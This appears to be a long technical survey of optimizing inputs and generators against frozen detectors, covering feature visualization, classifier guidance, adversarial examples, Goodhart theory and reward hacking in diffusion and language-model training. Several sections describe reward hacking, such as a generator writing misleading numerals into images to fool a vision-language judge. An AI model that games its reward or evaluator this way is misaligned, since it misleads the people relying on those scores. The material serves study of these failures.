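# Optimizing Generated Inputs Against a Frozen Network's Features

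## Optimizing an input against a fixed network

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until it does well on a set of examples. After training, an engineer can instead keep the weights constant and adjust an image or a text until some chosen quantity that the network computes is high. A network whose weights are kept constant in this way is called frozen. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) traces the idea to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues, which proposed constructing the input that makes a chosen unit of a network respond most strongly. The same procedure is now also used to steer image generators, defeat classifiers and supply rewards for training language models. The result can be a recognizable picture or a more accurate text, but it can also be static,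 or something that looks normal and scores well for an unintended reason.

### Layers, features and gradients

A network processes its input in layers. The input might be the pixel values of an image or the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The resulting numbers are called activations, and each comes from one unit, or neuron. In vision networks, later layers respond to more complex features. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post about the image classifier GoogLeNet, describes a progression from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

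A feature is a quantity inside the network that responds to some property of the input. It can be one unit's activation or a weighted combination of many units' activations. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the longer article in the online journal Distill that accompanied the blog post, treats both alike. If a layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit, each weighted combination of units corresponds to a direction in that space. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a claim is false, from a network's activations. Probes are one kind of learned detector, a trained function that scores how strongly an input has some property.

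Ordinary training computes how the error changes with each weight. The same chain of derivatives extends one step further, to the input itself. The derivative of a unit's activation with respect to a pixel, as *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) explains, describes how to change that pixel's colour to increase the activation. Collecting these derivatives for all pixels gives the gradient, and the optimizer repeatedly takes a small step along it:

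$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ is the feature and $\eta$ is the step size. The weights do not appear because they do not change. $f$ usually has many local maxima, and the starting image influences which one the ascent reaches.

### The common problem

Most uses of the procedure choose an input $x$ to maximize a score $s(x)$, subject to a prior. The score is the value of the feature or the output of the detector. The prior is anything that keeps the search near natural inputs. In the simplest case it is a penalty $R(x)$ with weight $\lambda$, so the optimizer maximizes $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) gives total variation as an example of $R$. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalizes speckle.

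When a pretrained generator produces the images, the thing to choose is a whole distribution of outputs. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, write this version as

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[s(x)] - \alpha \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}),$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained generator's distribution and the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution $p$ has moved from it. The solution multiplies each output's original probability by $\exp(s(x)/\alpha)$ and rescales. With $\alpha = 1$, one extra point of score makes an output about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others; with $\alpha = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. A weak KL penalty therefore lets a high score outweigh a very low original probability. An output to which the generator gives probability zero stays at zero, whatever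 its score.

### What the optimizer adjusts

The most direct way to optimize an image is to adjust its pixels. Many researchers instead adjust the coefficients of the waves that add up to the image, which changes how easily the search reaches fine-grained noise. Text is harder to optimize because no small step leads from one token to another. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the network on the candidates to find the best ones. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) starts from prompts that a separate search builds from tokens with high probability under the language model.

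A second option is to adjust the path by which a generator makes an image. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, refining coarse structure into fine detail. At each step it follows the density gradient, the gradient of the log-probability of the data. (Diffusion papers call this "the score", which has nothing to do with a detector's score.) To steer it towards a class $y$, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, add the gradient of a classifier. The justification is Bayes' rule, applied to the noisy image at step $t$:

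$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \big[\, \log p_t(y \mid x) + \log p_t(x) \,\big]$$

The classifier supplies the gradient of the first term in the brackets, and the diffusion model supplies that of the second. In practice, a guidance scale multiplies the classifier's term, as *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) describes. At a scale of 1, the formula is exact if both networks are exact. A larger scale weights the classifier's term more heavily than Bayes' rule does.

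Most detectors are trained on clean images, but guidance has to apply them to noisy intermediate images. One remedy is to train a detector on noisy images. The other, which *RadAG* (2026) describes for any differentiable reward, is to have the generator predict the clean image from the current noisy one, score that prediction and backpropagate the gradient. But early predictions are blurry, so they still differ from the detector's training data, as Clark, Vicol and colleagues point out in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023).

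In a third approach, Clark and colleagues adjust the generator's weights while keeping the detector frozen. Later samples then benefit without a new search, but any error the generator learns to exploit also carries over to them.

### What the detector reveals to the optimizer

An optimizer with gradient access can differentiate through the detector to compute which change to each pixel would raise the score. With score access, it receives only the detector's output for finished samples. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) sorts methods for fine-tuning image generators by this distinction.

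The simplest method with score access is to generate many samples and keep the best. Reinforcement learning also samples outputs, but it assigns each a reward and changes the generator to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, a learned detector that predicts how a person or another expensive judge would rate an output. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats every denoising step as a decision and reinforces the steps that led to high-reward images. The method needs the gradient of the generator's probabilities but not the detector's gradient, so the detector can remain a black box.

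Some rewards, such as physical simulations, may have no usable derivative. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that gradient methods then need a learned, differentiable substitute. This substitute introduces errors even where the simulation is accurate.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, mention a hypothesis from earlier work that gradient access makes a detector easier to exploit. Gradient methods tend to raise the score faster, so after the same number of training steps they have usually optimized harder. Comparing methods at equal score is therefore a better test of the hypothesis than comparing them at equal steps.

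### What keeps the search near natural inputs

*Feature Visualization* arranges priors along a spectrum from weak to strong. With no prior, the optimizer tends to produce high-frequency patterns that activate the unit but mean nothing to a viewer. Penalizing total variation suppresses these patterns but also discourages legitimate sharp edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before every step makes the optimizer reinforce only patterns that still activate the unit after such changes. A learned prior is stronger still, and can, for instance, restrict the search to images produced by a generator. At the far end, the researcher skips optimization and looks through real images for the ones with the highest activation.

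A stronger prior makes the pictures more natural but harder to interpret. If a generator produces a convincing dog, the feature may respond to dogs or only to fur, in which case the generator added the rest of the dog.

For text, the equivalent of the smoothness penalty is a fluency penalty, which lowers the total when a language model assigns the token sequence a low probability. For trained generators, the usual prior is the KL penalty. Black and colleagues used no KL penalty and instead picked the last saved version of each model before its images visibly deteriorated, so the experimenter's judgment served as part of the prior.

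### Five uses of the same procedure

Feature visualization adjusts pixels or tokens, usually with gradient access, to show a person what a feature responds to, under whatever prior makes the result legible. Classifier guidance uses gradient access to adjust the sampling path, with the diffusion model's density gradient as the prior at every step. A perceptual loss measures the distance between two images in a frozen network's features instead of in pixels. In *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016) train image-transforming networks to make such distances small, using gradient access to adjust the weights while reference images constrain the result. Detector evasion alters an existing item until the detector gives the wrong answer, using whatever access the attacker has, with closeness to the original as the prior. *Learned Features*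 notes that for image classifiers this also means maximizing a unit, the one for the incorrect class. Feature rewards, as used in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), adjust a language model's weights by reinforcement learning. The rewards come from the scores of probes that read a frozen copy of the original model, and further reward terms for legible, on-topic text serve as the prior.

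The detector stays fixed in all five cases, unlike a discriminator, which learns to separate real data from a generator's output while the generator learns to fool it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this contest as the basis of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which diffusion models have since displaced as the mainstream method. Errors in a detector that keeps learning from the generator's current output (an adaptive critic) may not last long enough to be worth exploiting.

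### Degenerate and exploitative inputs

A degenerate input scores highly but has lost recognizable content or variety. For example, Black and colleagues rewarded a diffusion model for images that compress badly, and the model eventually produced only high-frequency noise. The reward was JPEG file size, with no learned detector involved. Noise does compress badly, so the failure came entirely from the choice of objective.

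An exploitative input looks plausible but gets its score from an error in the detector. In another run, the same researchers trained a generator to draw a requested number of animals. A vision-language model, which produces text from images, described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description matched the request. The generator learned to write the number in the image. One sample shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", which could lead the vision-language model to report six.

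The literature often calls both reward hacking, which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines for images as reward scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. It is useful to separate them because they need different checks. A viewer can spot a screen of noise at a glance but has to count the turtles to find the mistake there.

### Why accuracy leaves the question open

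A detector's accuracy is an average over a set of collected inputs. A colour image 224 pixels on a side consists of 150,528 numbers, and photographs make up a tiny part of the possible combinations of values. Test results are therefore weak evidence of how the detector behaves on the other combinations, which an optimizer can reach unless a prior prevents it. The classic example is in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), where classifiers with near-human accuracy on ordinary images assigned 99.99% confidence to pictures that people could not recognize as anything.

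Selection causes trouble even among natural-looking inputs. Suppose the score equals the true quality plus an error that averages zero over ordinary photographs. Whoever picks the image with the highest score picks partly for quality and partly for a favourable error, and a longer search has more errors to choose from. This does not mean that the errors must win. Where they are small compared with real differences in quality, and the prior confines the search to that region, optimization should improve the image. (Gradient access adds a complication, because a detector can give accurate answers and still have misleading slopes.)

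Prasad and colleagues argue that a highly expressive reward model can learn many different functions that all fit a limited set of labels, and that a simple probe on the network's existing features has fewer to choose from. This gives a reason to expect the probe to behave better under optimization, but more than one function still fits the labels, so experiments are needed to measure how much better.

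Several kinds of evidence bear on that amount. Mathematical analysis can show what must happen under stated assumptions, though real detectors may not satisfy them. Experiments on pixels and sampling paths can vary the prior or the type of access while holding the detector constant. Tests on human viewers and recorded neurons can show whether an optimized image affects a visual system that wasn't used to make it. Training runs put far more optimization pressure on a detector than a single image does, and can expose errors that appear only late. Records from detectors in public use measure evasion as it occurs, but they rarely isolate the cause because nobody controls the opponents' methods.

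Much of this work needs a held-out detector, one that the optimizer never used. The usual metric for images is FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images in one fixed image classifier. Lower values mean a closer match. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) notes that classifier guidance resembles an adversarial attack on a classifier, and raises the question of whether this is why guided models do well on classifier-based metrics such as FID. A held-out detector is less independent if it shares errors with the network used for optimization, and two networks trained on the same photographs may share many.

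## Theory: why an accurate detector can be a poor target

Simple mathematics shows how far an accurate detector can mislead an optimizer and when the damage stays small. The first difficulty is that thousands of tiny changes, each harmless alone, can add up to a high score.

### Many small changes add up

A linear detector for grey images of 100 by 100 pixels might compute its score by multiplying each of the 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. If the pixels vary independently from image to image, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, most of this variation cancels in the sum. The score then has a standard deviation of only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2.

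Now shift every pixel by 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Nothing cancels this time. The score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0, which is 10 standard deviations. In an image of only 100 pixels, the same shift moves the score by 0.02, and the standard deviation is also 0.02, so the score moves by 1 standard deviation. For $n$ pixels, weights of size $m$, a shift of $\varepsilon$ and noise of $\sigma$, the ratio is

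$$\frac{n\,m\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}\,m\,\sigma} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

Shifting each pixel by 0.02 in a random direction would typically move the 10,000-pixel score by a tenth of a standard deviation. Testing a detector with random noise therefore shows little about how much an optimizer can change its score.

Such a detector can still be very accurate. Suppose the object it should find changes a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, each by 0.5 in the direction of its weight. The object then raises the score by 400 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2.0, and a threshold halfway up misclassifies about one image in 3.5 million. The weights on the other 9,600 pixels don't help detect the object, but they barely reduce accuracy, so training does little to remove them. An optimizer can use them to reach the score of a real object without drawing any patch. If those weights were zero, the same shift of 0.02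 per pixel would raise the score by only 0.08.

The argument that small changes add up comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The paper proposes that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong, because the networks behave almost linearly. A shift of 0.007 per pixel was enough to change GoogLeNet's answer for a photograph. A shift of 0.25, which is much easier to see, raised a linear classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

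Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the role of dimension. They enlarged the images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side by interpolation, and the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier looked no smaller than before. The formula above explains this result, because neighbouring interpolated pixels vary together, so their variation no longer cancels and the standard deviation grows as fast as the shift. The effect therefore depends on the number of independent directions of variation. They also built two classes of images that differ only in whether the right half is black or white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noisy left half, and following its gradient from one class produced images of the other. In their account, a classifier becomes vulnerable to small perturbations when the boundary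 between classes tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary. The 9,600 useless weights tilt the boundary in a similar but milder way.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, because enlarging small images would have added no detail. Across a range of networks, attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate as resolution rose. Forcing one particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and that difference also shrank with resolution. The targeted case matters here because an optimizer always has a particular target.

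The linear argument concerns small steps away from a real image, but feature visualization often starts from noise. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) followed the gradient from random noise until a classifier gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. They repeated this many times and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spread over. For a standard classifier of colour images with 3,072 values each, the estimate was about 3,060, compared with 10 to 20 for real images of a class. Part of the gap may come from the method, because images made by starting from noise and stopping early keep much of that noise. But the starting noise cannot explain why, across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional classes. Even the most robust network assigned a far larger set of images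 to a class than people would.

### A small error can have a steep slope

The second difficulty arises even in one dimension. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that an input has some property, and suppose a detector computes

$$\hat p(x) = p(x) + \delta \sin\!\left(\frac{x}{\delta^2}\right), \qquad \hat p'(x) = p'(x) + \frac{1}{\delta}\cos\!\left(\frac{x}{\delta^2}\right).$$

The ripple changes the detector's value by at most $\delta$ but its slope by up to $1/\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the detector is never wrong by more than one percentage point, yet its slope can be wrong by 100. If the true slope is about 1, the ripple determines the gradient's direction almost everywhere, and an ascent with small steps stops at the nearest crest.

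Score access avoids this failure. If the detector's score is within $\delta$ of the true probability on every candidate, the highest-scoring candidate has a true probability within $2\delta$ of the best available. The ripple therefore supports the suspicion that gradient access makes a detector easier to mislead, although here it makes the search useless rather than producing an undeserved high score.

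Sahu, Banerjee and Wu extend the idea to classifier guidance in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*. They measure a classifier's error by its conditional KL, the KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities, averaged over inputs. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, equals this plus the uncertainty inherent in the labels. The guidance error is the squared difference between the true and predicted gradients of the log-probability. They prove that, assuming little more than a differentiable true probability and some inputs whose label is uncertain, there is a sequence of classifiers whose conditional KL shrinks to zero while the guidance error grows without limit. The proof multiplies the true probability by a ripple, $1 + \delta_n \sin(n x_1)$, whose frequency $n$ rises faster than its height $\delta_n$ falls. In a 50-dimensional simulation,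 increasing $n$ from 10 to 1,000 cut the conditional KL from about 0.02 to 0.002 but raised the guidance error from about 4 to 300.

Their positive theorem rules out such ripples. It assumes bounded data and a twice-differentiable classifier whose gradient and curvature stay within limits that the true probabilities also obey. A conditional KL of $\varepsilon^2$ then gives, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

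$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x \log p_t(y \mid x) - \nabla_x \log \hat p_t(y \mid x)\big\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{d\,\varepsilon}{\sigma_t^2\,P(y)},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise at step $t$ and $P(y)$ is the frequency of the label. Because the bound contains $\varepsilon$ and not $\varepsilon^2$, reducing the conditional KL 100-fold reduces it only 10-fold. Sahu and colleagues also construct a case with error of this order, so no general proof can improve the dependence on $\varepsilon$.

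The theorem requires a very accurate classifier: $\varepsilon$ must be at most $P(y)/\sqrt{2}$, which for 1,000 equally common classes means a conditional KL of at most 0.0000005. A training loss cannot confirm that a classifier is this good, because nobody knows how much of the loss is inherent uncertainty. The expectation is also over noisy versions of real images of the class, whereas a guided sampler applies the classifier to images it generates. A further theorem bounds the error of the finished samples, but the bound's denominator contains $P(y)$ raised to the power of the guidance scale. With 1,000 equally common classes, raising the scale from 1 to 2 loosens the bound 1,000-fold through this factor alone. Actual samples may be much better than the bound guarantees.

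A small experiment by the same researchers suggests that smoothness matters in practice too. They trained two handwritten-digit classifiers with the same layers but different activation functions, one smooth and one with kinks. Their accuracy on noisy images was almost equal, at 86.7% and 86.1%. The smooth classifier had smaller gradients, and a held-out classifier recognized more of its guided samples as the requested digit. Changing the activation function can affect a network in other ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of smoothness.

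Gradients can also mislead for reasons other than kinks and ripples. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that a classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. One way is to add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, the raw number for each class that the classifier's last step converts into a probability. This leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of $g$ to the gradient of every logit. Maximizing a logit therefore also pushes the input toward higher $g$, while maximizing the log-probability is unaffected. The choice between the two can matter even when they agree on every test image.

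### Why some gradients look like the object

Following the gradient of a robust classifier can produce recognizable objects, whereas the gradient of an ordinary classifier tends to look like noise. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the difference geometrically. Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all pixel values. Some small changes to a natural image lead along the surface to other plausible images, and the rest lead off it. A detector has off-manifold robustness if it responds much less to changes that lead off the surface than to changes along it.

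The derivation takes two lines. For a small random change $u$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the score $f$ changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$. Write $\nabla_{\text{off}} f$ for the part of the gradient that points off the manifold and $u_{\text{off}}$ for the same part of the change. Then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2} \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma^2\,\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\sigma^2\,\|\nabla f\|^2} = \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

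The left side measures sensitivity to unnatural changes, and the right side is the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. The two are equal in the limit of small changes. For example, if natural images vary in 20 directions out of 3,072, a detector that is equally sensitive to all directions has more than 99% of its squared gradient pointing off the manifold. An optimizer that follows this gradient will mostly add noise.

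Robust training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss preserves sensitivity in the natural directions, which lie along the data manifold. A classifer must respond to some changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but ignoring changes that lead off it does not increase its loss on real data. A moderate penalty therefore mainly removes off-manifold sensitivity. This is a theorem for linear models with a penalty on the size of the weights, because the best weights are always a combination of the training images. For deep networks it remains a hypothesis, which they tested by training classifiers of small colour images with several methods at increasing strengths. Off-manifold sensitivity fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold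 also fell and accuracy dropped sharply.

The classifiers' gradients most resembled a diffusion model's density gradient at an intermediate level of robustness, so a more robust classifier is not always a better target. The measure of resemblance was LPIPS, a distance computed from another frozen network's features, so the finding depends partly on a learned detector of visual similarity. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) still relies on this account to justify measuring distances between images with robust networks.

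However, another theorem in the 2023 paper shows that even an ideal classifier's gradient contains only what distinguishes one class from the others, not a whole object. If the background is independent of the label, the gradient does not change the background, and presumably does not change any part of the animal that all the classes share. Those parts have to come from something else, such as the density gradient in classifier guidance. Moreover, the equivalence holds for small changes around a real image. An optimizer that takes many steps along a curved surface can leave the surface even if every step starts in the right direction.

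### What the KL penalty and best-of-n select

The remaining difficulty would exist even with perfect gradients, because it comes from selecting on an imperfect score. Under a KL penalty, optimization aims for the reweighted distribution given earlier. To derive it, write $\pi_0$ for the pretrained generator's distribution and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, and define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,\exp(s(x)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_0}\big[\exp(s(x)/\beta)\big].$$

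Taking logarithms gives $s(x) = \beta \log Z + \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$. Substituting this into the penalized objective for any distribution $p$ yields

$$\mathbb{E}_p[s(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $p$. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, points out that if the original generator makes two images equally often, only the difference between their scores determines how often the optimized generator makes one relative to the other. Adding 10 points to every score would therefore change nothing, but scoring the worse image higher would make it more common than the better one.

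Best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, also moves the distribution by a calculable amount. Assume there are no ties, and let $u$ be an output's rank on a scale from 0 (the lowest score) to 1 (the highest). Ranks of ordinary samples are uniform. An output at rank $u$ wins if the other $n-1$ samples fall below it, so selection multiplies its probability density by $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor among the winners:

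$$\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = -1/n$. For $n = 100$ this is about 3.6, and for $n = 1{,}000$ about 5.9 (in natural-logarithm units, or nats). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that with a finite set of outputs the formula is an upper bound and can overstate the true divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives similar bounds for other measures of divergence.

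Best-of-$n$ makes an output at most $n$ times as likely as before, however rare or high-scoring it is. The KL-penalized optimum $p^*$ has no such limit. It also depends on the scores' numerical values, whereas best-of-$n$ depends only on their ranking. For example, cubing every score would leave the winner of each batch unchanged but could change $p^*$ greatly.

### How much of a high score is quality

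Suppose the score is the sum of true quality $V$ and error $X$, which are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Given a score of $s$, quality and error have the same expected value by symmetry, so the expected quality is $s/2$. If the variances differ, the expected quality is a fraction $\sigma_V^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2)$ of the score, which is 80% when the error's standard deviation is half that of quality.

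Half of the gain in score then comes from error, but the other half is a real gain in quality and keeps growing. The best of 100 samples has an average score of 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8, and the best of 1,000 has averages of 4.6 and 2.3. Under the KL-penalized optimum, the factor $\exp(s/\beta)$ splits into one factor for quality and one for error. Each raises the average of its part by $1/\beta$, so quality improves indefinitely as the penalty weakens. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version for cases where quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ as $t$ grows, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

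Heavy-tailed error can eliminate the real gain. If the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for every $t$ above 1, while quality remains normally distributed, the error exceeds 10 once in 1,000 outputs, but quality exceeds 10 less than once in $10^{23}$. Almost every output that scores above 10 therefore has a large error and ordinary quality. Kwa and colleagues show that as the required score rises, the expected quality of the outputs that reach it returns to the unoptimized generator's average. This requires the error to have a heavier tail than quality. If both had the same heavy tail and a finite mean, the symmetry argument would still give half.

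A KL penalty does not necessarily help in the heavy-tailed case. With the same error distribution, scores above one million originally occur with probability $10^{-18}$. If they instead occur once in 100,000 outputs, the average score rises by more than 10. The KL divergence is only about $10^{-5} \times \log(10^{-5}/10^{-18})$, or 0.0003 nats, because so few outputs change. The other 99,999 outputs are as good or bad as before. $Z$ is infinite in this case, so the formula for $p^*$ does not define a distribution. Kwa and colleagues call the outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They add that such distributions are only one family of high-scoring solutions, and that actual training may find others.

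Capping a detector's score rules out infinite rewards but doesn't make the detector safe. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generator that produces a bad output with small probability $\epsilon$ and a good one otherwise. Good outputs have quality 0 and score 0. Bad ones have quality −1, but the detector scores them 1. If $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, the detector's mean squared error is only 0.0004. But in the KL-penalized optimum, the odds of a bad output are $\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\exp(1/\beta)$, so 1.5% of outputs are bad at $\beta = 0.2$ and 69% at $\beta = 0.1$. Best-of-100 sampling would choose a bad output only about 1% of the time, and reaching 69% would take thousands of samples per choice.

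The general theorem bounds the loss by the product of two quantities, the variance of the detector's error on some set of labelled outputs and the largest factor by which optimization makes an output more common than it was in that set. In the example, the factor is almost 6,900, large enough to outweigh the small average error. The theorem also suggests a remedy of labelling outputs like those that optimization will produce. Labelling ordinary samples would reveal one bad output per 10,000 checked. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the detector with labels from nearer the optimized distribution reduced reward hacking, but the same procedure with ordinary samples did not.

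Errors can also depend on quality even when their average does not. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with variance 1, and the detector makes errors only on outputs with quality between −1 and 1. Those errors are normal with variance 4, so they are light-tailed, and they average zero at every level of quality. Yet a very high score is far more likely to come from a large error on a mediocre output than from exceptional quality. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting quality at 0, but working through the example gives 1, because outputs at the top of the mediocre range need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. Either way, quality stops improving as the score keeps rising.

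### Which assumptions real detectors meet

Some of the guidance theorem's conditions are easy to check. Image data satisfy the boundedness assumption because pixel values have limits. A network is twice differentiable if its activation functions are smooth, but not if they have kinks, as the common ReLU does. The theorem also limits how often gradients and curvature may be large. These limits are harder to verify, and Sahu and colleagues warn that typical deep classifiers may violate them.

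Most evidence on the tails of scores comes from language models. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one. The smaller model's scores looked light-tailed. The larger model's scores looked light-tailed on the chat model's texts but were ambiguous on random tokens. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. These samples provide little evidence about very rare outputs. If bad outputs have odds of 1 in 10,000, as in the example, a sample of 16,000 would contain one or two, which could easily go unnoticed.

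A direct search for high-scoring token sequences can find more extreme examples. The best sequence that Kwa and colleagues found was so improbable that using it for 1% of outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. But a newer attack by Zhang and colleagues, TOMPA, finds nonsensical token patterns with abnormally high rewards, so whether a reward model appears safe depends on how hard people have searched for such patterns.

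Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of heavy tails by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power (keeping their signs) while training a small language model. With a KL penalty, scores from a stronger reward model used only for evaluation rose and then collapsed. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making any single output much more common, largely prevented the collapse. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but because the researchers created the heavy tails themselves, it does not show how often real reward models have them.

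The least plausible assumption is that quality and error are independent. With light tails and independence, more optimization should keep improving quality, but in experiments with learned reward models, true quality eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, though they allow that stronger searches might find heavy tails.

Theory also does not prove that small perturbations can fool every image detector. A well-known theorem proves this for high-dimensional data, but only if no class packs its images too densely into any region. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes become more densely packed as resolution rises, so quickly that the theorem guarantees nothing about them. Robust detectors may therefore be possible in principle. Networks still became easier to fool in the same experiments, and it is not yet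 known whether this is because of the geometry of images or the design of the networks.

The outcome for a particular detector depends on how its errors relate to quality among the outputs the search reaches, and test data collected before the search rarely include those outputs. The formulas for $p^*$ describe the end point of optimization, but a training run may stop earlier, while quality is still rising. Finding where quality stops rising requires experiments with the actual detector, prior and optimizer.

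## Experiments that change pixels directly

When the score is a single unit's activation, researchers call the procedure activation maximization. Adjusting pixels directly makes it easy to see how much the result depends on the prior.

### Fooling images

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that LeNet or AlexNet would classify with high confidence. LeNet reads handwritten digits, and AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their main search method was an evolutionary algorithm that needs only the classifier's scores. It stores the best image so far for each class, alters a copy of one chosen at random, and uses the copy to replace any stored image it outscores. They also tried gradient ascent.

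The evolutionary search used two encodings. The direct encoding stores and mutates every pixel value separately, so its images look like static. The indirect encoding stores a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates. One mutation alters many pixels at once, which favours symmetry and repetition. This encoding had already produced recognizable objects on a website where people chose which images to breed.

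With LeNet, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, and the images looked nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with the static produced by the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, though 45 classes passed 99%. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, about the same as the 86.7% for photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly. Its images often contained fragments of the target, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, but a viewer who did not know the label would not have guessed it. Many images repeated one fragment, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. The indirect encoding's more orderly search space raised the scores without producing whole objects, because a few distinguishing details were enough.

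Gradient ascent also reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognizable images. Since the evolutionary search never used a gradient, misleading slopes cannot be the whole explanation.

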